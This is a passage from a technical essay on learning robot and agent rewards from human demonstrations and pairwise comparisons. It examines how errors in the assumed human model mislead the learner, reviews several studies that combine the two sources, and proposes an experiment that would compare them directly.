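A wrong discount factor, for instance, now causes a detectable mismatch between predicted and observed choices. With β = 1, the earlier person with γ = 0.9, who chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.3 in three steps, takes the immediate reward 51 per cent of the time. A learner that knows both rewards from short clips but assumes γ = 0.99 predicts 44 per cent.

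The same check fails to detect the error when viewers judge by regret and the learner assumes return, because the resulting reward predicts the same demonstrations. It does detect the harmful mixture of return and regret, because an owner walking to the goal is inconsistent with a reward for pacing along the top row forever.

However, a conflict doesn't show which human model is wrong. The owner's four percentages could equally come from someone who really values the rug at 0.5 and exaggerates the dirt when watching clips. Real people produce conflicts like this. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues which suggests that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, in which case their driving and their answers can't both show how the car should drive.

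Agreement between the two data sources also doesn't show that both human models are right. The owner who didn't know there was a rug under the dust sheet gave the same misleading evidence in both tasks.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Methods that combine the two sources usually start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had an agent imitate an expert at nine video games and then learn a reward from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The agent made no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration.

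Adding either source could also make the agent perform worse. This happened with demonstrations in the racing game Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation made the agent much worse unless the learner also labeled demonstration clips as better than clips of the agent's early play. Apart from these automatic labels, Ibarz and colleagues used the demonstrations to train the agent's policy and not its reward, so most of their runs don't test a joint likelihood.

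In robotics, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan et al., 2019) used demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward and comparisons to refine it. Bıyık and colleagues developed this method further. Their robot asks the question with the largest expected information gain, which favours questions whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. They offer a proof that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last.

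The proof covers a single question. It extends to a series only if picking the best next question each time produces the best series, which isn't guaranteed. More importantly for a misspecified learner, the theorem measures information under the assumed human model. If that model is wrong, the demonstrations can make the robot confident about the wrong reward. It then asks about whatever it is still unsure of, which may not be what it has got wrong. The robot also stops asking when the expected information is no longer worth the person's time, so if it is overconfident, it can stop before its questions expose the error.

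Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested a version of this problem with a simulated person who gave ten demonstrations of how a robot arm should carry a utensil or a cup of coffee, but ignored one or two of the four features that mattered. The standard learner used the demonstrations as its starting belief about every feature. The alternative learner discarded what they implied about the neglected features and relied on comparisons for those. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the alternative did 13.0 per cent better after five comparisons and 11.3 per cent better after ten. The largest gain for a single combination was 30.8 per cent.

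In the example with the rug, this method would recover the correct ratio of 2. The learner must correctly identify the neglected features, which it does from how features vary across the demonstrations. When it wrongly flagged a feature that the person had demonstrated well, it discarded good information and did worse at first. A test based on variation also can't be expected to catch consistent mistakes. For example, someone who always keeps the cup too far from a laptop because they misjudge the distance would seem to be paying attention to that feature.

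Twelve people then answered comparisons in the coffee task. Correcting the starting belief and telling people which feature to concentrate on each improved the inferred reward. The experimenters gave the learner the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't test the diagnosis of which features people neglect. Their simulations also showed a drawback of directing people's attention. Someone who judges by one feature alone gives no information about how to trade it off against the others, and when one feature was neglected, the early gains partly disappeared as the number of questions grew.

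### Experiments that put the sources side by side

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, most of which involved simulated robots learning to move. They repeated the procedure with five datasets, each containing 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. Feedback about groups of similar moves generally did best overall, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

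They then added noise to both kinds of data. For comparisons, they perturbed the returns before deciding which clip was better, so the order changed mainly for pairs with similar returns. For demonstrations, they perturbed the recorded states and actions without rerunning the simulation. As the noise increased, the correlation between the learned and true rewards fell further for comparisons than for demonstrations, although it started lower for demonstrations. Correlation predicted behaviour poorly. In a task with a humanoid robot, demonstrations led to near-expert performance despite a low correlation.

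The experiment doesn't show that demonstrations tolerate errors in the human model better than comparisons do. One parameter controlled the amount of noise in both sources, but it flipped answers in the comparisons and blurred recordings in the demonstrations. The learner also treated each demonstration as a comparison in which the expert's clip beat a clip of random behaviour, so a blurred recording still counted as the winner. This likelihood contains no planner, so it can't produce the errors that a wrong discount factor or transition function causes through the planner.

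Metz and colleagues also combined the sources by averaging the six learned rewards. The average matched the best single kind of feedback in one running task but did no better than a typical one in a walking task. In a second version, they gave more weight to rewards with less uncertain predictions. This weighting can help when a source has too little data, but it doesn't protect against a wrong human model, because a learner can become very certain from thousands of answers that share a bias.

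*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares the sources at equal numbers of queries in a small gridworld, measuring the share of possible rewards that remain consistent with the data. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every budget from 1 to 20 queries, although comparisons had nearly caught up by 15. With unlimited data, comparisons left a smaller share than demonstrations. A demonstration counts as one query but rules out alternatives in every state it passes through. Comparisons can also rank two bad paths, which optimal demonstrations never do.

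The choice of questions also mattered. In grids with lava, randomly chosen pairs of paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so many comparisons gave the learner little information. When a teacher who knew the true reward chose the grids and the feedback, the performance loss in unfamiliar grids was zero or close to zero for comparisons, for demonstrations, and for demonstrations combined with another kind of feedback. But this teacher never made mistakes. If the teacher is fallible, the efficiency of demonstrations becomes a risk, because a learner that infers a lot from each demonstration can also be misled more by a faulty one.

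*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to learn what each of several values means, such as comfort or sustainability on a car journey. It then uses demonstrations to learn how much weight a particular agent gives to each value. In a firefighting simulation with 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned rewards predicted more than 98 per cent of preferences correctly, and the learner recovered the agents' weights almost exactly.

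In a simulation of Shanghai's roads, the learner reproduced the agents' routes but did not always recover their reward weights. One agent's weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the learner inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also save fuel, so both sets of weights led to the same routes. They could lead to different routes in a city where fast roads use more fuel.

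If a wrong human model leads the learner to infer a wrong value from comparisons, this division of labour prevents the demonstrations from correcting it, because they can only reweight the rewards that came from comparisons. The experiments don't show how serious this problem is, because the learner received exact preference strengths instead of people's answers and exact visit counts instead of sampled demonstrations. The simulated agents also behaved largely as the learner assumed.

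### Ways to limit the damage

An experimenter can calibrate each source by asking people to pursue a reward that the learner already knows. Suppose the owner of the room practises with penalties of 1 for both the rug and the delay. When steering, they avoid the rug 56 per cent of the time and the delay 73 per cent of the time. The single β that fits best is 0.60, and using it for the demonstrations raises the inferred ratio from 1.1 to only 1.3. Checking each feature separately instead shows that the owner gives the rug a quarter of its proper weight when steering, and correcting for this restores the ratio of 2. If the owner's practice comparisons fit the known reward, the experimenter also learns that the error comes from the demonstrations.

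Calibration can detect errors that carry over from practice to the real task, such as clumsiness at the controls. It can't detect a false belief about the real environment if people practise in a different one. It also can't detect that people are mistaken about what they want, because the experimenter supplies the practice reward. Some biases don't carry over reliably even between practice rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues found with optimists and pessimists.

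Another approach is to trust the data less when no reward explains them. Merker and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Bobu and colleagues in which the robot checks how well its candidate rewards explain the person's input and flags input that none of them explains. This can reveal that the person cares about something missing from the robot's list of features, but it can't catch an error that some wrong reward explains well. For example, the owner who plans only two moves ahead looks just like someone who enjoys having the robot on the rug.

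Lowering confidence in only one source is riskier. If the learner in the example fits β_D along with the penalties, it estimates β_D at 0.46 and the inferred ratio rises from 1.1 to 1.4. This improves the inference if the comparisons are right, but makes it worse if the demonstrations are right, because the true ratio is then 0.5. The fit gives more weight to the source with the more decisive choices, which may not be the more accurate one.

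The learner can also ask questions to test the human model, though these are often poor questions for learning the reward. Bıyık and colleagues criticise an older selection rule for treating a pair of identical clips as a perfect question, although the answer contains no information about the reward. Occasional identical pairs would still reveal whether people favour the clip on the left. Repeating a question shows how consistent their answers are.

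An experimenter can test the two sources against each other by showing people their own demonstration next to an alternative. The owner in the example drives over the rug 62 per cent of the time when the other option is a minute's delay, but prefers the delay 73 per cent of the time when comparing clips of the two. About a dozen answers would usually be enough to notice the difference, and the owner could then explain which choice they stand by. The test works for slips and bad planning, but it fails when the same false belief affects both tasks, unless the clips show people what they had missed.

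### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above applies the same human-model error to both sources with equal human effort. Metz and colleagues used different kinds of noise, the machine-teaching paper used a perfect teacher, and Merker and colleagues put the error only in the demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues came closer by having short-sighted simulated people give either five demonstrations or five comparisons. But five demonstrations contain many more choices than five comparisons, and the experiment was designed to test whether fitting β helps with each kind of feedback.

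A direct test would give the demonstrator and the judge the same wrong discount factor, or the same false belief about the environment, and increase the error in small steps. It would use the same amount of human time for each data source, since a demonstration usually takes longer than answering a comparison. It would also need to evaluate the inferred reward both in the environments where the data was collected and in new ones.
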